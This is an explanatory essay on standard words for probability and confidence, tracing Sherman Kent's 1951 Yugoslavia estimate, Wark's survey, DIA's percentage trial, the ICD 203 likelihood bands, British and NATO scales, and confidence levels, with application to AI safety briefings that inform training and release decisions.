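# Standard words for probability and confidence in AI safety briefings

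## What problem are standard words for probability meant to solve?

A verbal probability scale is a fixed list of words and phrases for probability, each tied to a range of percentages. Organisations adopt one so that a writer who puts "likely" in a report and a reader who acts on it have roughly the same odds in mind. United States intelligence agencies now use such a list, set out in a directive called ICD 203, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own. It is an open question whether a scale would improve safety briefings, the short texts people use to make decisions about training or releasing AI systems. The case for these lists in intelligence work goes back at least to a misunderstanding in 1951.

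### The Yugoslavia estimate

On 20 March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates issued NIE-29, a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies) on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from that spring, reproduces the key paragraph. The office listed several ways the Kremlin might weigh the risk of war with the West, admitted that it could not tell which applied, and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility", which was the only indication it gave of how likely an attack was.

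Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had presided over the draft. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after the estimate was published, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent replied that he personally took it to mean about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had read it as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board, and the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

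So one member put the odds at four to one against an attack, another put them at four to one in favor, and both had agreed to the same sentence. Kent writes that this perhaps shook him more than the Board's failure to make itself understood by its readers. NIE-29 was the twenty-ninth estimate since the Office's founding, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

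The CIA has since released some of the drafts, in which the phrase changes but no odds appear. The 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) described an attack as a possibility that "cannot be overlooked". The 20 February revision called it "a serious possibility", and a 2 March revision called it "a real possibility". Readers of the drafts can't tell whether the estimated likelihood had changed or only the wording. The phrase also remained in use after Kent's discovery. In the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), published on 4 May, the agencies repeated "serious possibility" and wrote that new military preparations gave it "added emphasis". A reader who had taken the original to mean 30% could not tell whether to move to 35% or to 60%.

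### Kent's table and its opponents

Kent begins his essay with a briefing officer who points to a map and makes three statements. First, there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. This is as near to plain fact as intelligence gets, since a camera recorded it from a known position. Second, it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is a judgment based on strong but circumstantial evidence (only military aircraft are on the field, many of them in protected parking bays), and Kent puts it at about 90%. Third, it is "possible" that the country will lengthen the runways and use the field for strategic bombers, or, if the officer is bolder, it "probably" will. There is almost no evidence for this, and perhaps nothing yet to know, because the other government may not have decided. Kent argues that the most important passages in intelligence writing consist largely of judgments and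 speculation, since governments guard most closely what outsiders most want to learn. Most of the meaning of such passages is therefore in qualifying words like "almost certainly" and "possible".

He and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to give those words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that no reader would infer them from the words. They then started again from the numbers, with five steps between impossibility and certainty. The last column of the table below is calculated from the margins they gave.

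| Term | Probability | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted to keep the word for important matters when the writer can say only that they are neither certain nor impossible, and to use it without modifiers such as "serious", "distinct" or "remote". He illustrates how little the word rules out with a race track, where it is possible that any of ten horses will win, including the one with three legs.

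The table is rough. It has no term for a 15% chance, which falls between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but in his note to readers he explains "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four. These problems are small, given margins of "give or take about" 10 points. A footnote raises a more serious problem. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but a writer who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will probably sound far more dismissive than he means to. Kent says only that there are ways around this and that they take more words. This is a problem for anyone reporting on dangers, because readers must not dismiss a 30% chance of disaster.

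Some of Kent's colleagues objected to the whole project. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians", and admitted that he did not mean "poets" kindly. One of them told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". They also defended loose phrases such as "may well". An analyst might write that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in mind because the evidence does not support "probably", but "may" alone leaves out part of what the analyst thinks. Kent answered that the missing part is a hint of odds, and that "may well" lets a writer quote odds while dodging responsibility for them. Kent seems to have the stronger argument when somebody has to act on the sentence. The poets had a better point about readers. There are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and a carefully chosen "probable" is lost on a reader who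 takes in only the general feel of a passage. Kent conceded that this was true, but wrote that he deplored it.

The mathematicians also disagreed with one another. Photo-interpreters had their own definitions, under which "possible" meant that one explanation of a site was more likely than the others they had considered, close to what Kent called "probable". Attachés graded reports from 1 to 6, with "possibly true" as grade 3. An official could read "possible" in two or three official senses in one morning. Kent's chart ended up on a few office walls. Some people wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate, many laughed at it, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. He also doubted that anyone could have enforced one, because no drafter would tell the Director of Central Intelligence that his handwritten revision used a forbidden phrase.

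### What intelligence staff took the words to mean

Kent based his argument on one estimate and a handful of colleagues. In the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a broader survey. Responses came from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, respondents picked a chance out of 100, in steps of ten, or marked "Not Applicable". Wark counted a consensus on an expression if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% marked "Not Applicable".

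By that standard, 16 of the 41 expressions had an agreed meaning and 25 did not. For eight of those 25, at least a fifth of respondents rejected the question.

| Expression | Most common answer: analysts | Most common answer: policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
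| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 81% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Might | 50 | 50 | 66% | 59% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

Analysts disagreed about the meaning of "serious possibility" about as much as the Yugoslavia story would suggest. Their answers ranged from about 25% to 95%, with two separate peaks. Most respondents placed plain words such as "probably" near Kent's figures without being given a table. An exception was "probably not", which Kent put at 30% and both groups most often put at 20%. Policy officers also tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did, so they took the analysts' words to convey less certainty than the analysts intended.

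Wark's agreed range for "unlikely" is still wide, at 10% to 30%, so a risk at the top of the range is three times the risk at the bottom. Because the form offered only multiples of ten, respondents could not show whether a phrase meant 1% or 5%, a difference that matters when the subject is a rare catastrophe. Wark acknowledged that the conditions were informal and that he could not exclude bias from supervisors' attitudes or from colleagues filling in the form together. Only one of the 303 respondents said that no number suited any of the expressions, but he suspected that people who disliked the idea had not replied. With those cautions, the survey suggests that a standard list is less needed for "probably" than for the looser phrases, which it would mainly serve to keep out of key judgments.

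### The people who decide

In AI development, the reader in the Policy Planning chairman's position is the person or board that decides whether a system may be trained further or released. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust are told of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers' systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them with oversight from a board committee. In May 2026, OpenAI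 (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach.

Executives and directors can hardly reassess the evidence themselves, because it covers several kinds of harm, many separate evaluations and a set of safeguards whose strength is disputed. They rely on what experts write about it, and the shorter the text, the more they depend on each qualifying word. Summaries also leave out caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables of figures that rested largely on guesswork, and it printed a warning across them in red in case the tables were separated from the pages that explained them. An AI may also write the briefing. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, they "might be responsible for much of the research and analysis" behind risk assessment.

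### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

Suppose a safety briefing contains the sentence "the model is unlikely to help a novice build a weapon". One approver takes "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that the model would give such help, another 20%, and a third 40%. All three vote for release, believing that they agree. This spread is plausible, since a fifth of the analysts in Wark's survey did not place "unlikely" between 10% and 30%, even though all the analysts worked in one profession.

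The approvers differ over likelihood, which is how probable an event or claim is. Confidence is how well founded that judgment is. A developer might estimate a likelihood of 20% after two employees spent an afternoon questioning the model, or after a controlled trial with several hundred novices. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but the estimate from the afternoon of questioning deserves low confidence, and one more day of testing could change it a lot. An approver who takes "low confidence" to mean "low probability" has seriously misread the briefing.

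Kent had no separate scale for confidence, and a footnote in his essay shows why one was needed. Analysts liked to write "we believe it is likely". Kent pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, multiplying them would give odds worse than 3 to 2, when the writer meant 3 to 1. He ruled that "likely" should express the odds and "we believe" should not change them. Yet he thought the writers had reason to feel uneasy, since "likely" on its own could sound more certain than the situation warranted. They were trying to report how well supported their judgment was, but the only scale they had was for probability.

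Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a developer's staff assign 20% to each of 100 separate claims, and about 20 prove true, the staff are well calibrated at that level. A single claim is not enough to judge calibration. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, but that does not settle whether 65% or 20% was the better estimate in March. Loose words make the check impossible even over a long record, because an author who has written "unlikely" 100 times can claim to have been right whether 5 of the events happened or 40.

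### Where a briefing can fail

A briefing can go wrong because the writer's belief is wrong, because the words don't match that belief, or because the reader misinterprets the words. Suppose the true chance of the model helping a novice is 40%, but the evaluator believes it is 20%, perhaps because the testers gave up too early. No choice of phrase can correct that error. The words fail to match the belief if the evaluator then writes "very unlikely", out of habit or because a launch date is near. The reader misinterprets the words if the evaluator writes "unlikely" to mean 20% but the approver takes it to mean 5%. Kent named the last two problems as the difficulties of his trade: finding a phrase that fits what the estimators mean, and recovering that meaning from the phrase.

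These errors can add up or cancel out. In this example, an approver who reads "unlikely" as 40% would have the correct figure by luck. The Board's case was more complicated because its members didn't share a single belief. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%, and the phrase hid this disagreement from everyone, including the members. A safety briefing with several authors can hide disagreement in the same way.

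A published scale can affect which words a writer chooses and how a reader interprets them, provided that the writer consults it and the reader knows it. It doesn't directly change the writer's belief, but it might do so indirectly. If the Board had been forced to choose between "probable" and "probably not" for Yugoslavia, it would have discovered in the meeting that its members disagreed, and it might have gone back to the evidence.

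## What must United States intelligence analysts write when they mean "likely"?

Since January 2015, American intelligence analysts who write "likely" must mean a chance between 55% and 80%. The rule is part of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which James Clapper signed as Director of National Intelligence. Sherman Kent had given up on an agreed vocabulary about fifty years earlier. In between, one agency tried printing percentages in its reports but later stopped, although most readers who answered its survey liked them.

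### The 1976 trial of percentages

Only one agency officially used Kent's table, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Daniel Graham, an Army officer who had worked under Kent, later ran DIA's estimates branch. Kent recalled that DIA printed the table inside the cover of its estimates and used its vocabulary strictly. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces what DIA did next, using declassified memoranda and interviews.

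Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman read the reports and complained that they often could not tell how reliable the data were. They wanted analysts to quantify the uncertainty. Graham, by then DIA's director, had the idea for a trial. His colleague Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in May 1976, told Marchio that both men thought that if weather forecasters could be more precise, analysts could too.

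In January 1976 DIA began adding a percentage and a letter to judgments in some of its notices, appraisals and estimates. The percentage gave the probability that the judgment was right, and the letter, from A to C, gave the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers of the notices what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages, which they said made them trust the information more and gave credibility to briefings based on it. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July DIA dropped the letters and began putting a percentage on every major judgment in the notices.

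This is fairly weak evidence that the numbers helped. Only 17% of readers replied, probably the ones who cared most, and readers can trust a forecast more even when it is no better.

The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but he thinks the main reason was the loss of its supporters. In 1976 the White House abolished the committee that had pressed for better treatment of uncertainty. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted in 1975 that explicit statements of uncertainty would be useful. There was also little demand outside the Pentagon. Researchers for an April 1977 CIA study interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence, and none of them cited the numerical experiments as a model. They were satisfied with "probably"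 and "likely", though they admitted that readers interpreted the words differently.

Several analysts in the trial worried, as Kent's "poets" had, that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, told Marchio that the percentages did not always work well because some analysts lacked training and the agency did not consistently check whether their judgments came true. Mathis's complaint seems more serious, because analysts who never see the results can't learn whether they are well calibrated.

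### From the Iraq estimate to a binding rule

For the next 25 years, estimates varied in how they expressed probability. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space program used a five-step scale, from "very low" (under 10%) to "very high" (over 90%). At least four estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for key judgments. Most others used probability words without defining them.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, which stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either. The estimate was too certain, unlike the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate, which had been too vague. A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that analysts had failed to state the basis for their most critical judgments, or the assumptions behind them. It called for "routine analytic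 practices for quantifying uncertainty". A scale of terms could not have fixed the Iraq estimate by itself, because analysts who firmly believed in the weapons could have written "almost certainly" and followed the rules without showing how thin the evidence was.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the separate intelligence agencies. The act also required ODNI to set analytic standards for all of them, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023).

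Soon after the commission reported, the National Intelligence Council began printing a box called "What We Mean When We Say" in the estimates it produces. The box arranged the terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", without percentages, so readers could tell that "likely" meant better than even but not how much better. It also defined looser phrases. "Might" meant that the analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually for lack of information. "We cannot rule out" meant that an event was unlikely but worth mentioning because of its consequences.

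ODNI issued the first ICD 203 on 21 June 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* quotes its passage on objectivity, which told analysts not to distort an assessment to support a policy or please an audience. ODNI staff drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but according to Marchio the office never approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council advised the agencies to use numerical probabilities whenever possible, because analysts could not evaluate their accuracy over time without them. By December 2014, when Marchio's article appeared, ODNI was proposing an adaptation of Kent's table that would let analysts use either numbers or matching words. Clapper signed the revised directive on 2 January 2015.

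### The likelihood rule

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) requires any report that expresses likelihood to use one of two sets of terms. The directive prints the two sets as rows above a shared row of percentages. The table below shows these rows as columns and adds the width of each band.

| First set | Second set | Probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 01–05% | 4 points |
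| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 05–20% | 15 points |
| Unlikely | Improbable (improbably) | 20–45% | 25 points |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 10 points |
| Likely | Probable (probably) | 55–80% | 25 points |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 15 points |
| Almost certain(ly) | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 4 points |

Under the directive, analysts are "strongly encouraged" not to mix terms from the two sets. A reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference when the writer only wanted variety. A report that does mix terms must include a disclaimer that they indicate the same assessment of probability. Analysts also must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

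Words such as "possible" and "may well" appear in neither set, so an analyst who wants to convey odds has to choose a band. The directive leaves unclear whether a bare "70%" would comply, although the 2014 proposal included that option. It also doesn't require a report to print the table, so a reader who has never seen ICD 203 gets only the word unless the agency adds a key.

Neighbouring bands share their boundaries. A 20% chance is both the top of "very unlikely" and the bottom of "unlikely", and the bands also overlap at 5%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. Two analysts who agree on exactly 20% can therefore use different words and both be right. The overlap matters because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5%, 20% and 80%.

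There is no term for a chance below 1% or above 99%. An analyst who puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 can write "almost no chance", but in the table that term means at least 1 in 100, which overstates the estimate at least a hundredfold. The directive gives no reason for these limits. Stopping analysts from claiming certainty may be sensible, but the lack of a term for chances below 1% is awkward because the directive also asks analysts to take particular care over improbable events with large consequences.

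In percentage points, the range for "unlikely" is about six times as wide as the range for "almost no chance". But "almost no chance" is less precise as a ratio, since the top of its range is five times the bottom, compared with 2.25 times for "unlikely". The ratio usually matters more to someone weighing a possible catastrophe, because the expected loss is five times as large at 5% as at 1%.

ICD 203 permits "unlikely" and "improbable" for chances of up to 45%, though Kent was uneasy about calling even a 30% chance "improbable". Most analysts in Wark's survey placed "unlikely" between 10% and 30%. Under the directive, the lower half of that range is "very unlikely", so an analyst who follows ordinary usage can break the rule without noticing.

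### The standards around the scale

The likelihood rule belongs to the second of nine "tradecraft standards" that every report must meet. In brief, analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. separate evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. address what matters to the reader;
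6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it has not changed;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, objected in a *case for analytic tradecraft reform* that listing relevance fifth makes it look like a minor concern.

The standard on uncertainty covers more than the words in the table. Analysts should also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would make them more or less certain. A report that says only that a coup is "unlikely" uses an approved term but doesn't meet the rest of the standard. It would need to add, for example, that the judgment assumes the army is loyal, that the last good report on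 the officers is a year old, and that a sudden round of dismissals would change the estimate.

The seventh standard requires a report to state, without boilerplate, how its major judgments compare with those already published and what new information or reasoning led to them. The requirement would have helped readers of the May 1951 review of the Yugoslavia estimate, who had to guess whether the odds had changed. The bands are wide, so the term alone might not show a change. For example, a risk can double from 22% to 44% and still be correctly called "unlikely".

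Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also make sure that the reader receives the message they meant to send. Reports should therefore address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later check the judgment. "Instability is likely" is almost impossible to score because it gives no date or specific event, unlike "The government will probably fall by June."

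### How British and NATO analysts would word the same estimate

Britain and NATO have scales similar to the American one, but they divide the range of probabilities differently. British government analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office in the Cabinet Office. NATO's intelligence doctrine has a scale of only five terms. The table shows how an analyst under each system would word the same estimate, with each term's range in brackets.

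| Estimate | ICD 203, first set | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost no chance (1–5%) | Remote chance (up to 5%) | Highly unlikely (under 10%) |
| 8% | Very unlikely (5–20%) | No term | Highly unlikely (under 10%) |
| 15% | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |
| 30% | Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (25–35%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |
| 42% | Unlikely (20–45%) | Realistic possibility (40% to under 50%) | Even chance (40–60%) |
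| 50% | Roughly even chance (45–55%) | No term | Even chance (40–60%) |
| 70% | Likely (55–80%) | Likely or probable (55–75%) | Likely (60–90%) |
| 85% | Very likely (80–95%) | Highly likely (80–90%) | Likely (60–90%) |
| 97% | Almost certain (95–99%) | Almost certain (95% and above) | Highly likely (over 90%) |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, so no number has two names. A writer whose estimate falls in a gap, such as 8% or 50%, must round it up or down to find a term. The gaps may discourage arguments over differences of one or two percentage points, which few analysts could justify anyway. The British and NATO scales both run from 0% to 100%, so they include a term for a 1-in-10,000 chance. "Remote chance" is a crude term for it, though, because it also covers an event 500 times as probable.

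The British yardstick uses "realistic possibility" for probabilities just below even, which is a strange choice given Kent's advice to use "possible" without modifiers or odds.

Analysts in allied countries read one another's reports and can misunderstand them. As the 42% row shows, an American would call an event unlikely when a NATO officer would call it an even chance. "Likely" is a little safer, because 60% to 75% counts as "likely" on all three scales. But a NATO officer would also write "likely" for 85%, and an American reading the word by ICD 203 would take it to mean no more than 80%.

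### Amendments since 2015

ODNI has made two technical amendments to ICD 203, and neither changed the likelihood table. The first put ODNI's analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicisation, at the head of a network of similar officials in other agencies. DoD OIG dates this amendment 21 December 2022. The searchable text of ODNI's scanned copy gives 21 January 2022, which can't be right because the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022.

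The second amendment, apparently from June 2023, requires agency heads to make sure analysts receive annual training on the standards. Congress had ordered this in a defence act of December 2022, which also required agencies to report how compliance with ICD 203 counts in performance reviews, bonuses and promotions. In December 2025, U.S. Congress (2025) passed further provisions on the training and on an annual survey of analytic objectivity. According to *Senate Report 119-51*, which explains the Senate's version of the bill, the training change was meant to add instruction on avoiding political bias.

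ICD 203 seems to have remained in effect into late 2026 without a new revision. In July, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived page with a notice that the policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", still listed its title. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* listed the 2015 version and no successor that month. In autumn, ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reported that new DIA guidance on judging an enemy's will to fight directs analysts to follow ICD 203.

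### Whether analysts use the scale

Intelligence staff approve of the standards in principle. *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed every part of ICD 203 they were asked about. In a 2021–22 ODNI survey, 87% of respondents across the agencies said they felt empowered to uphold the directive's principles. These answers describe attitudes and don't show whether analysts consult the table when they write.

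Some analysts may not have known the table. DoD OIG examined three military intelligence centres and U.S. Cyber Command. It found that newly hired and military analysts at all four had not been trained in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber Command had not held any boards to evaluate its reports since March 2020, though no formal rule required it to.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" but rarely checked the table to decide which term applied. The former analyst also thinks much of the best work reached readers by email or telephone, where a seven-step scale is inconvenient.

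This is one person's recollection, with no count to support it. It is also unclear what would qualify as using the framework, since "likely" and "unlikely" are both on ICD 203's list. If the account is right, analysts use the scale's words without choosing them for their ranges. That is worse than ignoring the scale, because a reader who looks up "likely" finds 55–80%, a range the writer may never have considered.

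The author proposes replacing the seven bands with four, one of which is "possible", at 30–50%, and uses "unlikely" for chances below 30%. The author argues that analysts would use a simpler scale more often, and that broader ranges would be more accurate because nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But ICD 203 requires that much precision only at the two ends of the scale, and its "likely" and "unlikely" bands are each 25 points wide.

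The complaint that the scale is cumbersome is harder to dismiss, since a rule that analysts ignore doesn't help readers. But the author's own example counts against the proposal. The author sat through several debates about whether an event was "likely" or "very likely", and thinks "likely" would have been enough for the customer. Such a debate can reveal that one analyst has 60% in mind and another 90%, which is the kind of disagreement that "serious possibility" concealed in 1951. Merging the lower bands would be even worse, because if "unlikely" covered everything under 30%, an analyst would use the same word for a 1% chance of disaster and a 25% chance.

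## What does "high confidence" mean, and why do its users disagree?

ICD 203 ties "likely" to a range of percentages, but it does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. According to ODNI, an analyst's confidence may rest on logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not specify how much of each is needed for "high" confidence, and it does not require analysts to use the levels. The definitions come from elsewhere and have changed over time.

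### The National Intelligence Council's definitions

The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons sorted its main judgments into high, moderate and low confidence without explaining the terms. According to *Explaining Uncertainties*, part of a 2004 Senate report on the intelligence failure, the "high" group included the claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether "high" meant that the sources were good or that the analysts felt sure.

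The National Intelligence Council later printed definitions in its estimates. The table condenses those in *Iran* (2007), the council's estimate of that country's nuclear intentions.

| Level | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and credibly sourced, but its quality or corroboration falls short of a higher level |
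| Low | The information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmentary for solid inferences, or the sources raise significant concerns |

The council warned that a high-confidence judgment could still be wrong. Its definitions are also looser than they look, because an analyst with poor information can claim high confidence if the question is easy. The word "plausible" also makes confidence depend partly on likelihood, since a report seems more plausible if its contents already seemed probable.

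In 2005, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, they had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in autumn 2003. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can pause a program it means to resume. But the National Intelligence Council conceded that Iran now looked less determined than the council had thought.

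Several of the 2007 judgments used both scales in one sentence. The council assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. A hurried reader may think "low confidence" cancels "probably". The council also judged with moderate confidence that Iran could make enough enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009 at the earliest, but added that this was "very unlikely". It is unclear whether the moderate confidence applied to the date, the low odds or both.

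ICD 203 has banned such sentences since 2015. An analyst would now have to write something like "Iran has probably imported some weapons-usable material. We have low confidence in this judgment because our sources are few and contradict one another."

The ban doesn't stop an analyst from leaving out the likelihood. In 2007 the council had "high confidence" that Iranian military entities were working on nuclear weapons until 2003, but gave no likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* objects that if the agencies knew this, they had no reason to write "we assess", and if they didn't, they should have added a term such as "virtually certain". The objection seems right. A reader who gets a confidence level and no likelihood will probably treat the confidence level as the likelihood.

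### Different criteria in different agencies

In 2019 researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, argued that it was time to refine or replace confidence levels. ODNI (2024) released their paper after a freedom of information request. The researchers found that most agencies had adopted the council's three levels but disagreed about how to assign them. All gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, and the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Two agencies with the same excellent source could therefore report different levels if only one lowered its confidence because of an untested assumption.

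"Confidence" had several meanings long before ICD 203. In 1953 a memorandum on Soviet production statistics proposed recasting each estimate to show the relative confidence it deserved, much as a statistician gives a margin of error. In 1984 an intelligence committee on weapons and space systems drew up a "Confidence Level Table", but the table matched likelihood terms to numerical probabilities. In an internal discussion in 2012–13, an analyst suspected that colleagues were trying to use one scale to communicate ideas that needed at least two.

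Senior readers were confused too. Their complaints led Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, to issue guidance in 2013 that separated the two kinds of statement. The guidance covered the council's products and material in the President's Daily Brief. Other offices could decide whether to use confidence levels. His rule became the ban in ICD 203, but the arguments continued. The council hired a contractor to work out what the levels conveyed, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

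The researchers also noticed "what appears to be a default to 'moderate'" in most reports, but they give no count, so this is an impression. Analysts have an incentive to choose "moderate", because writing "high" risks embarrassment and writing "low" risks being ignored. If nearly every judgment gets a "moderate", readers can't use the label to decide which ones to question.

The paper offers four options: reinforce the levels with clearer common guidance, refine the concept behind them, replace them with something else, or do nothing. Under the first option, the researchers wanted the guidance to go through a trial, and possibly be rejected, before anyone issued a final version. They doubted that better guidance would be enough because they suspected that the concept itself was flawed.

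### Can an analyst be almost certain with low confidence?

Part of the difficulty is that confidence and likelihood are distinct but not independent. The researchers illustrate this with two reports about invented countries. They call the first plausible, in which Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and the analysts have moderate confidence in this judgment. They call the second nonsensical, because it says that Sylvania will almost certainly invade but that the analysts have low confidence in this judgment.

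The second sounds wrong because "almost certain" means at least 95% under ICD 203. Invasions on any given day are rare, so an analyst normally needs strong evidence to reach 95%, but "low confidence" means the evidence is weak. A probability near the middle of the scale is compatible with either high or low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that a forecaster may give a candidate a 50% chance after a rigorous study that shows a tied race, or because she has not studied the race at all. In a discussion of the 2007 Iran estimate, the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) similarly doubted that confidence levels were "independent of the estimative language".

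But "nonsensical" is too strong. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then CIA director, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In Hayden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, he had no real doubt that the site belonged to a weapons program. But analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead, so he could offer the judgment only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy on pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat and that low confidence in a weapons program made a strike very hard to justify, and he decided against one.

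Hayden was nearly certain because of what he knew about reactors and governments in general, but he had low confidence because he lacked direct evidence about this program. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient before running any tests that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, because so few people have it. In AI development, an evaluator might be almost certain that a small, untested model can't design a weapon, because much larger models have failed. An approver would want to know both that the chance is tiny and that nobody has tested the model.

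Both Sylvania reports stop at the word "because", before giving the reason. Suppose the second continued, "because we have no sources in Sylvania, but its army has invaded on this date in each of the last 30 years." The combination would then make sense. Readers can't tell from the level alone which kind of weakness "low" refers to, so they need the reason.

### Splitting confidence into three parts

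Friedman and Zeckhauser think the idea of confidence is worth keeping, but that a single scale combines three different things. The first, which they call second-order uncertainty, is an analyst's uncertainty about which probability the evidence supports. For example, two evaluators may both put a risk at 20%, but one thinks any sensible reading of the evidence gives between 15% and 25%, while the other could accept anything from 2% to 60%.

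Their three parts are:

- **Reliability of available evidence:** how far the judgment rests on facts about the case and how far on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely plausible estimates differ.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and resources available.

These can vary independently. Climate scientists may have evidence that is reliable in this sense, because it comes from detailed simulations, and still get quite different results from different models. (The IPCC also rates evidence and agreement separately.) The chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and widely disputed, but another month of study would hardly change anyone's estimate.

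The parts also matter for different decisions. In classical decision theory, a 20% risk counts the same whether the evidence behind it is solid or thin. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that reliability still matters ethically and politically, because many people think a government shouldn't cause harm without concrete justification. A decision-maker can use the range of opinion to see where to ask questions. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why, Morell explained that the Iraq failure had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

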